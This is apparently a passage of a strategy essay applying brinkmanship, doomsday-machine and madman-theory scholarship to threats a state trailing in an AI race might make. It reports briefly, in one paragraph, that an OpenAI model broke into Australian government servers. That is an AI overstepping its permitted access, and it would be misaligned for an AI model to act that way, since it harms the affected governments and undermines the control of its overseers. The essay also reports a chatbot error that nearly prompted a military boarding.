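If both governments knew both critical risks, the one with the lower critical risk would give in at the start and there would be no crisis. In practice, each has to guess the other's resolve. Powell modeled brinkmanship under this uncertainty in the late 1980s. In the basic models, two states take turns, and each can either give in or raise the risk that the crisis will run out of control. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists, describe the risk in Powell's 1990 book as "autonomous", meaning that it grows as the crisis continues, without anyone deciding to start a war.

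States in these models keep escalating because each hopes the other is less resolved. Each refusal to back down is some evidence of resolve, because less resolved governments tend to drop out early. However, the more resolved state does not always win.

A much simpler example than Powell's shows why. Suppose the trailing state thinks its rival is equally likely to trust the settlement, with a critical risk of 2.7 percent, or to fear it, with a critical risk of 55 percent. The trailing state puts its forces on alert, which creates a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that four in five governments that trust the settlement would give in at this point, while governments that fear it never would.

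The leading state does not give in, which lowers the chance that it trusts the settlement from one half to one sixth (0.1 divided by 0.6). The trailing state's next available step carries a 10 percent risk, and taking it would require at least a 37 percent chance that the leading state will yield, so the trailing state backs down. If the leading state did trust the settlement, it has beaten a state whose critical risk is more than eight times its own.

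A government with little tolerance for risk therefore has a reason to look tough at first. A leading state can infer little about a trailing state's resolve from a single alert, because a bluffing government might well accept a 2 percent risk of disaster. It can infer more from several increasingly dangerous steps, since each would have persuaded some bluffers to stop.

In a later model, from 2015, Powell let states choose how much military force to use. More force improved a state's chance of winning a limited fight but also raised the risk that the fight would spread. If AI made the leading state's conventional forces much stronger, the trailing state would have less hope of winning a limited fight and more reason to rely on the risk of it spreading.

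### The Cuban missile crisis in numbers

In October 1962 American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October, after Kennedy had offered not to invade Cuba and, privately, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

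In Slantchev's classroom version of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets turn back because they foresee that the United States would fight. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, find this kind of explanation inadequate because a Soviet government that had foreseen the outcome would not have sent the missiles. They model the crisis as a game of chicken in which neither side knows how much the other fears disaster, and disaster becomes more likely every day.

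The game has thirteen daily rounds, from 16 to 28 October. If neither government concedes on a given day, nuclear war breaks out with a probability that starts at 1 percent and rises to 20 percent on 24 October, when the blockade took effect, and 75 percent on 27 October. It is 100 percent on the last day because Dixit and colleagues assume that the American invasion plans would then have gone ahead.

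A government gains W = 1 by winning, loses L = 1 by conceding, and loses C in a catastrophe. Each government knows its own C, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 10. One government in ten therefore has a C below 1, considers catastrophe no worse than conceding, and never gives in.

On the last day, a government concedes if

C > L + Wq / (1 − q),

where q is the chance that the other side concedes that day. Dixit and colleagues work backwards from this condition to find the value of C above which a government would concede on each earlier day. On 28 October q is 16 percent and the threshold is 1.19. On 22 October the threshold is 4.3.

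Governments that greatly fear catastrophe concede early, so a crisis that lasts leaves two hard-line governments facing each other just as the danger peaks. In the model, only governments with a C below 1.8 would still have been holding out on the morning of 27 October. Each had a 21 percent chance of conceding that day, which left a 46 percent chance of war.

The Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October to withdraw eventually, but to look for a better deal first. If that date marks its decision to concede, its C was about 4.3, and its critical risk would have been (1 + 1)/(1 + 4.3), or 38 percent. By this estimate, a government already planning to withdraw would have accepted more than a one-in-three chance of nuclear war to avoid withdrawing.

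Dixit and colleagues put the total risk of disaster over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis at 58 percent. That is hard to reconcile with their daily figures, which imply a total of only about 16 percent because most pairs of governments in the model settle within the first week. The real governments held out longer. Under the assumed daily risks, two governments that both held out through 27 October would have had only a 4 percent chance of avoiding war. Either the world was very lucky or the assumed risks are too high.

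Dixit and colleagues say that their inputs are informed guesses, and people at the time disagreed just as widely about the chance of war. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put it at 20 percent, and writers later attributed to him an estimate of between one in three and even. Ellsberg, who worked on the crisis as a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that Khrushchev had to back down because he had far fewer nuclear weapons. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because the leaders had been losing more control than he knew at the time.

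Much of that loss of control happened on 27 October, through actions that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. A Soviet commander in Cuba read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane. On a Soviet submarine near the blockade line, three officers had to agree before firing a nuclear torpedo. Two agreed, and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. During the crisis, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and General Curtis LeMay sent American bombers past their usual turnaround points without Kennedy's knowledge.

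### Who makes the last decision

The threat that leaves something to chance seems to require that a war can begin without anyone deciding to start it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that wars begin that way. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) sets out his argument about the outbreak of the First World War. Many strategists believed that the statesmen of 1914 had lost control to military timetables, and they built the theory of inadvertent war largely on that one case. Trachtenberg found little evidence for their belief. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had stopped trying to keep the peace and chosen to let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control" rather than a loss of it.

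Other scholars dispute his reading of 1914. But if he is right, a leading state could respond to a warning that events may get out of control by saying that this will happen only if someone allows it.

Powell had raised a similar problem in 1985. If each side can retaliate after any attack, starting an all-out war is irrational, yet someone must choose to start it. If that choice is implausible, the threat leaves nothing to chance. Leaders who controlled escalation would instead have to coerce their rival with limited punishments, which the two sides could trade without escalating to general war.

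Pauly and McDermott agree that a person usually keeps the final choice, unless a state has built a system that retaliates automatically, but they argue that chance still plays a part. An accident rarely starts a nuclear war by itself. Someone has to decide how to respond, and may be angry, frightened, humiliated or short of time. In their version of the cliff, a climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and must decide whether to climb back up or go further down. The other climber cannot predict the decision, and the injured one may not be able to either. They suggest that Vladimir Putin, for example, may not know in advance what he would do if someone crossed his red lines in Ukraine.

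They describe three sources of risk. Accidents can force a decision on a leader. A leader can lose self-control or badly misread the enemy. Other people can also escalate, either disobedient subordinates or an adversary whose limits the leader has unknowingly crossed. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and fear makes them more cautious, so a leading state that humiliates its rival may provoke a different reaction from one that only frightens it.

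This largely answers Trachtenberg's objection. If Bethmann Hollweg gave up on peace after weeks of strain, a leader in an AI crisis might do the same, and the rival would be in as much danger as if events had slipped out of control. The submarine incident fits the psychological account well. Whether the torpedo was fired still depended on a choice, but that choice happened to fall to three tired officers rather than to Moscow, and one of them disagreed with the others.

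The answer also makes brinkmanship less useful. Schelling's ideal version was a box containing a roulette wheel, which would start a war with a known probability each day until the rival complied. No government can set its leader's chance of losing his temper at 5 percent, or prove to a rival that it has done so. In the running example, the trailing state should create a risk between 2.7 and 23 percent, but it has no reliable way to do that. It could easily create too little risk to matter or more than it was willing to bear.

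Some specialists doubt that these threats have much effect. Joshua Rovner, in the discussion published by Hymans and colleagues, suggests that they may produce neither leverage nor escalation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser write of a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control instead of giving it up. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle that the threats are often ineffective, but think their overall effect is still unclear.

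The war in Ukraine recently tested such threats. Janice Gross Stein notes in the same discussion that the United States neither copied Putin's nuclear threats nor gave in to them. It warned that it would respond to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon with severe conventional force. Pauly and McDermott accept that this restraint seems to have brought some stability, though luck may have played a part. NATO kept its own troops out of the war but continued to arm Ukraine. The risk of escalation may have helped Russia deter direct intervention, but it did not compel the West to stop something it was already doing. A trailing state that wanted its rival to halt an AI programme would also have to compel rather than deter, which is harder.

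### What could get out of control in an AI race

An AI race does not create much of this risk on its own. Training a model does not bring two armed forces into contact the way the American blockade of Cuba did. A trailing state would have to involve its military to practise brinkmanship. It could raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, or start a confrontation where the two sides' forces already meet, such as around Taiwan. But it would also have to convince its rival that halting the AI programme would end the confrontation, which by then might continue for other reasons.

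Alerts are the most familiar source of danger. In a summary included by Hymans and colleagues, Pauly and McDermott say leaders raise the chance of an accident when they mobilise more forces, move them closer to the enemy, or give more officers authority to use nuclear weapons. A trailing state that had begun to doubt its second strike might do some of this purely to protect itself, as Pimpale expects. The leading state would then face a higher risk of war even if nobody had threatened it, and might be unable to tell whether its rival was preparing for an attack or applying pressure.

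Shorter decision times could make every alert more dangerous. Pauly and McDermott argue that time pressure pushes leaders towards fast, emotional thinking. They want governments to stop relying on launching at the first warning of an attack and to add checks before any nuclear order takes effect. But American officials favour military AI because it can speed up battlefield decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting. Faster analysis need not lead to hastier choices, because if a missile would take half an hour to arrive, a system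 that interpreted the warning sooner would leave a president longer to think. That benefit disappears if the rival uses the same technology to shorten the warning time.

Automated systems could also act in ways their owners did not intend. The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026) raises this possibility after news that an OpenAI model had broken into Australian government servers. Such a breach is embarrassing between allies, but if an American system broke into a Chinese military network during a nuclear alert, Beijing might mistake it for the start of an attack. Washington had to make a similar judgment when a Soviet commander shot down the U-2.

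An error involving AI may already have brought American forces close to a confrontation with China. The incident took place in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made it public on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military had an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's account, the US military planned to intercept the ship, armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were in the air. Before the operation began, it emerged that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

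One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The sources were anonymous, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported failure. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

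Even if the account is accurate, the incident was not brinkmanship, because nobody was using the danger to pressure China. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot worked under direct human supervision. War was at least two decisions away, since American forces would have had to board the ship and China would have had to respond with force. In Pauly and McDermott's terms, the error put the United States on a lower ledge, and people chose to climb back up.

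The incident is still relevant because such a mistake would be harder to catch in a nuclear crisis. In the spring, someone had time to check the report. With forces on alert and commanders expecting an attack, the same mistake might lead to a boarding before anyone checked, and an adversary would be more likely to assume the boarding was deliberate.

A trailing state that created this kind of danger would also need to be able to end it quickly once its rival complied, as Dixit and colleagues point out. The Soviets had some reason to worry about this in 1962, since LeMay still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. Missiles on a ship are easy to count, but checking that a rival has stopped an AI programme could take months. The trailing state would have to choose between standing its forces down on trust and keeping them on alert until it was satisfied.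 At 1 percent a week, a six-month alert would carry a total risk of 23 percent, which is the most the trailing state in the example would accept and more than eight times what a leading state that trusted the settlement would accept. If the leading state expected the alert to last that long even after it stopped its programme, it would have little reason to stop.

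## Binding one's own hands and seeming irrational

A plain threat of catastrophe fails because, once its rival has defied it, the state that made the threat can still choose not to carry it out, and would rather lose the race than do so. A government could try to solve this problem by arranging for the disaster to happen automatically if its rival defies it. It could also try to convince its rival that it does not weigh consequences the way other governments do.

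### Machines that leave no choice

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea of binding one's own hands to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could kill everyone on earth, connected to a computer and to sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. The Soviet Union could not hope that an American president would lose his nerve, because the president would have no part in the decision.

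In the worked example, a doomsday machine would leave the leading state with −1000 if it kept racing, so it would settle for 70. It would not have to be sure that the machine worked. If it trusted the settlement, it would give in whenever it put the chance of the machine going off above 2.7 percent, which is its critical risk. If it feared the settlement, it would give in only when it put that chance above 55 percent.

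The state that builds the machine takes a much bigger gamble. Let y be the chance that the rival gives in. Switching on a machine that is certain to work makes sense only if

60y − 200(1 − y) > 0, which gives y > 77 percent.

The machine required a 77 percent chance that the rival would yield, or 81 percent if it had a 5 percent chance of going off by mistake after the rival complied. A single step carrying a 10 percent risk of catastrophe required only a 37 percent chance.

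So the trailing state has to be confident that its rival knows about the machine and believes in it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets switch on a doomsday machine a few days before they plan to announce it, and it destroys the world without having deterred anyone. A real government would need to do more than announce its machine, since a bluffing government could make the same announcement. Nobody can test such a machine, and letting foreign inspectors examine it would show them how to disable it.

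Kahn thought a Doomsday Machine would be frightening and hard to disbelieve, but that no government should accept a device that could end humanity because of one error. He also described a version closer to an AI ultimatum, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its owner would publish a list of forbidden acts, and a computer would follow world affairs and blow up the world if the enemy committed any of those acts.

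Automating the threat works badly when the demand is about AI. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, and nobody disputes that one has happened, but they can't detect a training run. If the rule were precise, such as a cap on computing power, the leading state could approach the limit or hide what it was doing, while a vague rule might lead the computer to end the world over a misunderstanding.

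### The Dead Hand and delegated authority

The Soviet Union did build a retaliation system, though a more cautious one than Kahn's. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. Blair (2014) argues that neither superpower could safely have waited until after a nuclear attack to retaliate, because their command systems were so fragile. The Soviet system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985 and became known as the Dead Hand. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the high command and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered leaving out the officers but decided against it.

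Moscow kept the system secret, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Because a secret system cannot deter anyone, its main use was probably to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch at the first doubtful warning.

The Dead Hand is a poor precedent for a threat over AI. It was designed for retaliation after a nuclear attack, a response most people already found credible, and it still left the final decision to people.

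A government can also give its commanders authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower allowed certain senior officers to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. North Korea has made its arrangement public in a September 2022 law that requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Publishing the law makes sense because it warns potential attackers that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation.

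If a ruler delegates the decision to start a nuclear war, someone else still has to make it. In a war that has destroyed the capital, the officer in charge may have no one to consult. But an officer with orders to start a nuclear war because an American laboratory had missed a deadline could still contact the ruler and would have strong reasons to do so, which would return the decision to the ruler.

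Rulers have good reasons to keep the decision to carry out a threat to themselves. A machine or a distant commander may act on a false alarm, or fail to learn that the rival has complied. An officer who can launch nuclear weapons alone is also a danger to the ruler. Governments have mostly preferred milder commitments, such as the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2017) quotes Schelling's view that those troops could do little except die, in a way that meant the fighting could not stop there. A state trailing in the AI race has no equivalent, because it can't station soldiers at an American data centre.

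Some governments have also promised not to automate. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves in 2022 to human control over nuclear use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify these promises. They cover only AI, so a government could still give officers launch authority, and a system like the Dead Hand, with people in the bunker, might well comply. Even so, if China claimed that a machine would automatically retaliate for an American AI breakthrough, it would contradict Xi's commitment. As long as the pledge stands, the leading state can assume that a person in Beijing would have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

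### Signals that cost something

A government that can still choose whether to carry out a threat can make the threat more believable by accepting a loss, or the risk of one. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to do this. The government can sink costs, which means spending money or effort that it will not recover whatever happens, for instance by mobilising an army. Or it can tie its hands, which does it little harm at first but makes backing down later painful, for instance when a leader makes a public promise that his own people would punish him for breaking.

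Sunk costs can reveal how much a state cares about the outcome. A trailing state that could survive losing gains 60 from a settlement. One that believes losing carries a 50 percent chance of its own fall gains 210, because it moves from −150 to 60. If a military build-up costs 80, only the frightened state would build, even if both were sure it would win them the settlement. The leading state would learn that its rival's critical risk was closer to 81 percent than to 23 percent. It would not learn that the rival would choose certain catastrophe over losing, because the 80 is gone either way and the frightened state would still rather lose.

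An expensive measure makes a threat more credible only if the state would not have taken it anyway. China has several reasons to build more nuclear weapons, including American missile defences, so its build-up is weak evidence of how far it would go over AI. A sudden and expensive measure that made no sense except as preparation for a confrontation over AI would be stronger evidence.

Tied hands do affect the last decision, but in the example they would make the threat of certain catastrophe credible only if backing down were worse than −200. It is hard to imagine a public, or even a circle of party elders, that could punish a ruler that severely for avoiding a nuclear war. A smaller penalty matters mainly for brinkmanship. If backing down in public lowered the regime's payoff by 50, its critical risk would rise from 23 to 42 percent.

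In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. They also run a greater risk of war, because a leader who has tied his hands finds it hard to retreat when his rival stands firm. The model predicts that leaders will not bluff with either kind of signal. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, so a public vow does not prove that a leader will follow through, but it is better evidence than a private note from an ambassador, which a government can quietly ignore.

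### The uses of madness

Ellsberg gave the first full account of the other approach, seeming irrational, in "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture in Boston in March 1959. According to McManus's summary in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, Ellsberg considered a blackmailer who threatens a war that would ruin both sides, and argued that the blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". He might seem unpredictable, so that his opponent thinks there is at least a 1 percent chance that he will take any given action. Or he might seem perfectly consistent but have strange values, such as indifference to the costs of war.

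Ellsberg thought unpredictability most useful against an opponent who would tolerate only a very small risk of war. The leading state is such an opponent if it trusts the settlement. Its critical risk is then 2.7 percent, so it should give in if it sees a 3 percent chance that the trailing ruler is mad enough to carry out his threat. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

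Schelling argued more loosely that someone known to be reasonable can be at a disadvantage, because others can count on him to give way when that is sensible. His examples included a fanatical anarchist and patients in mental hospitals who got what they wanted by threatening to harm themselves. Unlike Ellsberg, he did not distinguish between different kinds of madness.

Seeming irrational differs from binding one's own hands, though people sometimes confuse the two, perhaps because both can involve reckless behavior in a game of chicken. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window becomes completely predictable, as Lawyers, Guns & Money points out. A driver who seems irrational stays in control of the car and relies on the other driver's doubts about him.

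The argument for madness seems to imply that governments should give in to any nuclear-armed ruler who might be dangerously unhinged. Few people would rule that out for any given ruler, yet governments do not give in to every ruler who makes a demand. One reason is that a madman may cause a disaster even if he gets his way. Suppose the leading state sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it defies the trailing ruler. Defiance is then worth 45 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000), so the leading state prefers the settlement at 70. But if conceding would still leave a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the settlement is worth only about 38 (0.97 × 70 − 0.03 × 1000), and the leading state does better to refuse.

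### Nixon's secret alert

The best-known attempt at a madman strategy took place in 1969. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to stop the war, and called this the Madman Theory. Nixon later denied the conversation. His own feelings about nuclear war seem to have been fairly ordinary. A week after he took office in January 1969, Pentagon officials briefed him on the country's nuclear war plans. According to Hoffman's *Four Minutes to Armageddon*, Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said afterwards that the briefing "didn't fill him with enthusiasm".

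Burr and Kimball (2015) describe how Nixon pursued the strategy. In the spring, he had the navy practise laying mines, hoping that Hanoi would expect a blockade. In July he sent word through a French intermediary that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" unless talks had made progress by 1 November. His staff drew up plans to bomb and mine North Vietnam, and a planning paper from September listed nuclear strikes on supply routes. In October, with large antiwar protests approaching and his defence secretary sceptical, Nixon dropped the attack and ordered a worldwide nuclear alert instead.

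The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The armed forces kept more bombers ready to fly, sent aircraft carriers and missile submarines to sea, and shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam. In the last few days, B-52 bombers flew with nuclear weapons. Nixon apparently hoped to frighten Moscow into pressing Hanoi to negotiate, but he also wanted to hide the alert from the American public and allied governments. Burr and Kimball report in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002) that the White House wanted measures that Soviet intelligence would detect but not find alarming, which is hard to reconcile with Nixon's attempt to seem irrational.

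Moscow seems to have noticed the alert without understanding it. On 27 October, the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, cite later interviews in which Soviet policymakers said they had seen the status of American forces changing but had no idea why. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, cite some evidence that the Soviets took the alert as pressure over their border conflict with China. The Soviets did not change their position on Vietnam. They had known Nixon for years, which probably made the threat less credible, and one Soviet official remarked that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly".

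Historians still disagree about why Nixon ordered the 1969 nuclear alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians, even with the full classified record, could not decide whether he was thinking of Vietnam or trying to deter a Soviet strike on China. Haldeman's diary supports the Vietnam explanation, because it records Kissinger saying on 17 October that the signals were meant to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. If specialists with access to American files cannot be certain of Nixon's purpose, the Kremlin had little chance of working it out at the time.

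Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, call the result "the worst of all worlds" because the alert was both dangerous and ineffective. To carry it out, Strategic Air Command relaxed some of its peacetime safety rules, and there was a near-accident involving a nuclear-armed B-52. Sagan and Suri write that commanders resisted some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out a few more vigorously than he had intended. Nobody had told the commanders what the alert was for, so they could hardly have tailored it to its purpose. A week after it ended, General Earle Wheeler, the most senior American officer, wrote that he could not judge its success without knowing its objectives.

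Secrecy was a major reason Nixon's 1969 alert failed, so a trailing state would cause less confusion if it paired its alert with a public ultimatum about AI. The leading state still wouldn't know whether the ruler meant it. Nixon had little control over his own signal, and the leading state should consider that an alarming move by a rival's bomber force may reflect a commander's enthusiasm more than the ruler's resolve.

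### Open threats and disbelief

Khrushchev had made his threats in the open, and they failed too. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He was known for drunken threats of nuclear war, and some Western officials thought he might really be unstable. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him a madman like Hitler. But Nixon, then vice president, met him in Moscow and decided the table-pounding was a show. According to Seitz and Talmadge, American leaders could not believe that Khrushchev would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin, especially while the United States had far more nuclear weapons.

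Khrushchev tried again in 1961 with John F. Kennedy. Kennedy told him that a nuclear exchange would kill seventy million people in ten minutes, and recalled that Khrushchev looked at him as if to say "So what?" The performance only made Kennedy more determined. Khrushchev then ordered the test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built, but he had already settled for a wall around West Berlin by the time it took place in late October.

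Seitz and Talmadge argue that rulers acquire their reputations early and cannot suddenly gain one for madness. This would be a problem for Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012 and whom few people regard as erratic. They also note that allies tend to restrain a leader who seems reckless. In late 1950 President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was in Washington, and Truman promised to consult Britain before any nuclear strike. Russia, which depends heavily on trade with China, might face similar pressure from Beijing.

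### When a reputation for madness helps

Seitz and Talmadge mostly discuss failures, which makes seeming irrational look like a hopeless strategy, but McManus argues that its success depends on the kind of madness rivals perceive. A ruler may seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally, or may seem to act without considering consequences. Either trait can be limited to one issue or affect everything he does.

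| How rivals see the ruler | Expected effect on bargaining | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Will pay almost any price over one issue | Helpful | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 |
| Loses control when someone defies him | Potentially helpful | Khrushchev over Berlin |
| Has extreme aims on every issue | Harmful | Saddam Hussein |
| Acts erratically without provocation | Harmful | Muammar Gaddafi |

A ruler who is fixed on one issue can make a threat that he is almost certain to carry out, and his rival can give way without expecting similar threats over other issues. A ruler who loses his temper is less persuasive, because some opponents who would yield if war were otherwise certain will resist if it is only possible. If a ruler is extreme about everything, any concession invites another demand, and his rival may prefer to fight before the ruler grows stronger. An erratic ruler might attack whether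 or not his rival complies, so complying does little to prevent war.

The cases fit the theory, though McManus presents them only as a first check, and other causes also contributed. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003 instead of accommodating either ruler, but it was also far stronger than either country. Hitler got the Sudetenland from leaders who thought he wanted only to unite Germans. Six months later he occupied Prague. His success shows that an apparently narrow obsession can persuade rivals, who may be badly wrong about how narrow it is.

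McManus (2019) also tested the idea statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, using news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness and comparing these reputations with later military disputes. She first tested whether one leader started a dispute with another, using 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders. She then tested whether the target responded with military action of its own, using 759 disputes. McManus (2020) corrected a coding error that affected all the main results.

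In the corrected figures, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were much more likely to become targets. By a rough calculation, such a reputation would raise a leader's chance of being challenged by a particular rival in a year from 0.7 percent, which is about the average, to about 6 percent. These leaders also got less from disputes they started. Targets resisted in 42 percent of all the disputes, and a strong reputation for madness would raise that to roughly 59 percent. The second estimate rests on only about 14 disputes.

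When someone else started the dispute, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with military action. The result is not conclusive, because there were only about 49 such disputes, but it suggests that a leading state should not treat a rival leader's reputation for madness as a forecast of his actions. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since journalists may call a leader mad because he is already heading for a confrontation, although McManus measured reputations a year earlier and controlled for recent disputes.

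A slight reputation for madness did seem to help leaders whose countries held less than about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military capabilities, by making their targets less likely to resist. McManus suggests that weak states gain because a rival that concedes to them has less reason to fear what they will do next. A state can be behind in AI without being militarily weak, so the result applies more clearly to North Korea than to China.

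The experimental evidence is somewhat more favorable to the madman strategy. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries, but also significant disadvantages at home that may cancel them out. Psychologists have also found that anger and emotional volatility can win concessions in ordinary negotiations. These studies isolate the effect of apparent madness better than historical cases can. But participants in surveys and laboratory negotiations do not face nuclear war, and they usually do not have to deal with the same person again. An autocrat may avoid some of the domestic disadvantages, at least until the officials around him decide that he has become a danger to them.

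Donald Trump's volatility brought some modest gains in his first term, including small trade concessions from South Korea, according to Drezner's *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?*. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue that his later tariff threats were less effective because he retreated when markets fell, which showed that he did care about costs. He also kept changing what he wanted from Canada, so Canadian officials could not tell which concession would satisfy him. Fortune (2026) adds that unpredictability becomes less effective once everyone expects it, and cites his pressure on Iran and over Greenland. Trade disputes are very different from nuclear threats, and Trump leads the stronger side, but the leader of a state losing an AI race who threatened disaster every few months would probably meet the same disbelief.

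### A narrow fear

A regime that fears losing the AI race looks most like the case in the first row of McManus's table. It may trade, negotiate and avoid war like any other government, yet accept terrible risks over this one issue because it expects defeat to destroy it. Such a regime would have an unusually large stake in the outcome, for reasons its rival could understand, and would not be mad.

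The theory is harder to apply to AI, though. McManus reasons that a rival can concede to a ruler with one obsession because the concession won't lead to further demands. A concession on AI might, since advanced AI could affect military power, economic growth and nearly everything else the two states might later dispute. If the leading state stopped while its rival caught up, it might face the next demand from a weaker position. This is less of a problem if the trailing state demands something narrow, such as a promise not to use AI against nuclear forces, because meeting that demand gives it little new power.

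An assessor can check whether a ruler's fear is limited to AI by comparing how he behaves on AI with how he behaves on other issues. A ruler who refuses to compromise on AI but bargains normally over tariffs and fishing rights is more credible than one who threatens war over all three.

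## Threats to attack the leading state's AI programme

Nuclear war, unsafe racing and the destruction of shared resources would all harm the trailing state along with its rival. Sabotaging the rival's AI programme would harm the rival first, and if it worked, the trailing state would be better off. The leading state therefore has more reason to believe a threat of sabotage. But attacks that carry little risk for the trailing state may not be enough to stop the programme, and more severe attacks that might succeed could start a war.

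### The ladder of sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that any great power would disable a rival's AI project if the rival seemed likely to turn its lead into lasting dominance, or to lose control of its AI, which could endanger everyone. A rival that expected this might not attempt the project.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert interference with the rival's models, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down before anyone does worse damage.

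The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and can't undo it, so strategists call it deterrence by punishment. Sabotage would be meant to stop a rival before it had superintelligence, which is deterrence by denial. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

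This difference makes the threat more credible. In the worked example, a trailing state gained nothing by causing a catastrophe once its rival had defied it. Sabotage might still save the trailing state from losing the race, so it may want to attack even after being defied. Its threat to attack would then be a warning in Schelling's sense.

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM instead relies on a constant threat of striking first. This is a strong objection to MAIM as a way of keeping the peace, but it doesn't make the threat less credible.

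### What each kind of attack is worth

Let s be the chance that an attack stops the leading state's programme, and e the chance that it escalates into catastrophe. If the attack works without escalating, suppose the trailing state ends up as well off as under a settlement, worth 60. If it fails, the trailing state loses the race, worth 0. Attacking is then worth

(1 − e) × 60s − 200e,

compared with 0 for doing nothing. A regime that sees a 50 percent chance of its own fall values losing at −150, so it gains

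(1 − e) × [60s − 150(1 − s)] − 200e + 150

by attacking. Suppose the leading state values a wrecked programme at 60, slightly less than a settlement, because it has also lost its investment. If it races on and the attack comes, it can expect

(1 − e) × (100 − 40s) − 1000e,

compared with 70 for settling. The probabilities below are invented, like the values.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the programme | Chance of catastrophe | Gain to a regime that can survive losing | Gain to a regime that sees a 50% chance of its fall | Worth of racing on to the leading state |
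|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act of covert sabotage | 10% | 0.1% | +6 | +21 | 95 |
| A large cyberattack | 20% | 1% | +10 | +41 | 81 |
| Strikes on data centres | 50% | 20% | −16 | +74 | −136 |

Either regime would carry out a threat of covert sabotage or a cyberattack. The leading state can believe both threats and still race on, because its payoff would be 95 under sabotage and 81 under a cyberattack, compared with 70 from settling. It would settle if it expected strikes on its data centres, but only the frightened regime would launch them. That regime's threat to bomb data centres would be sincere even if its nuclear ultimatum was a bluff.

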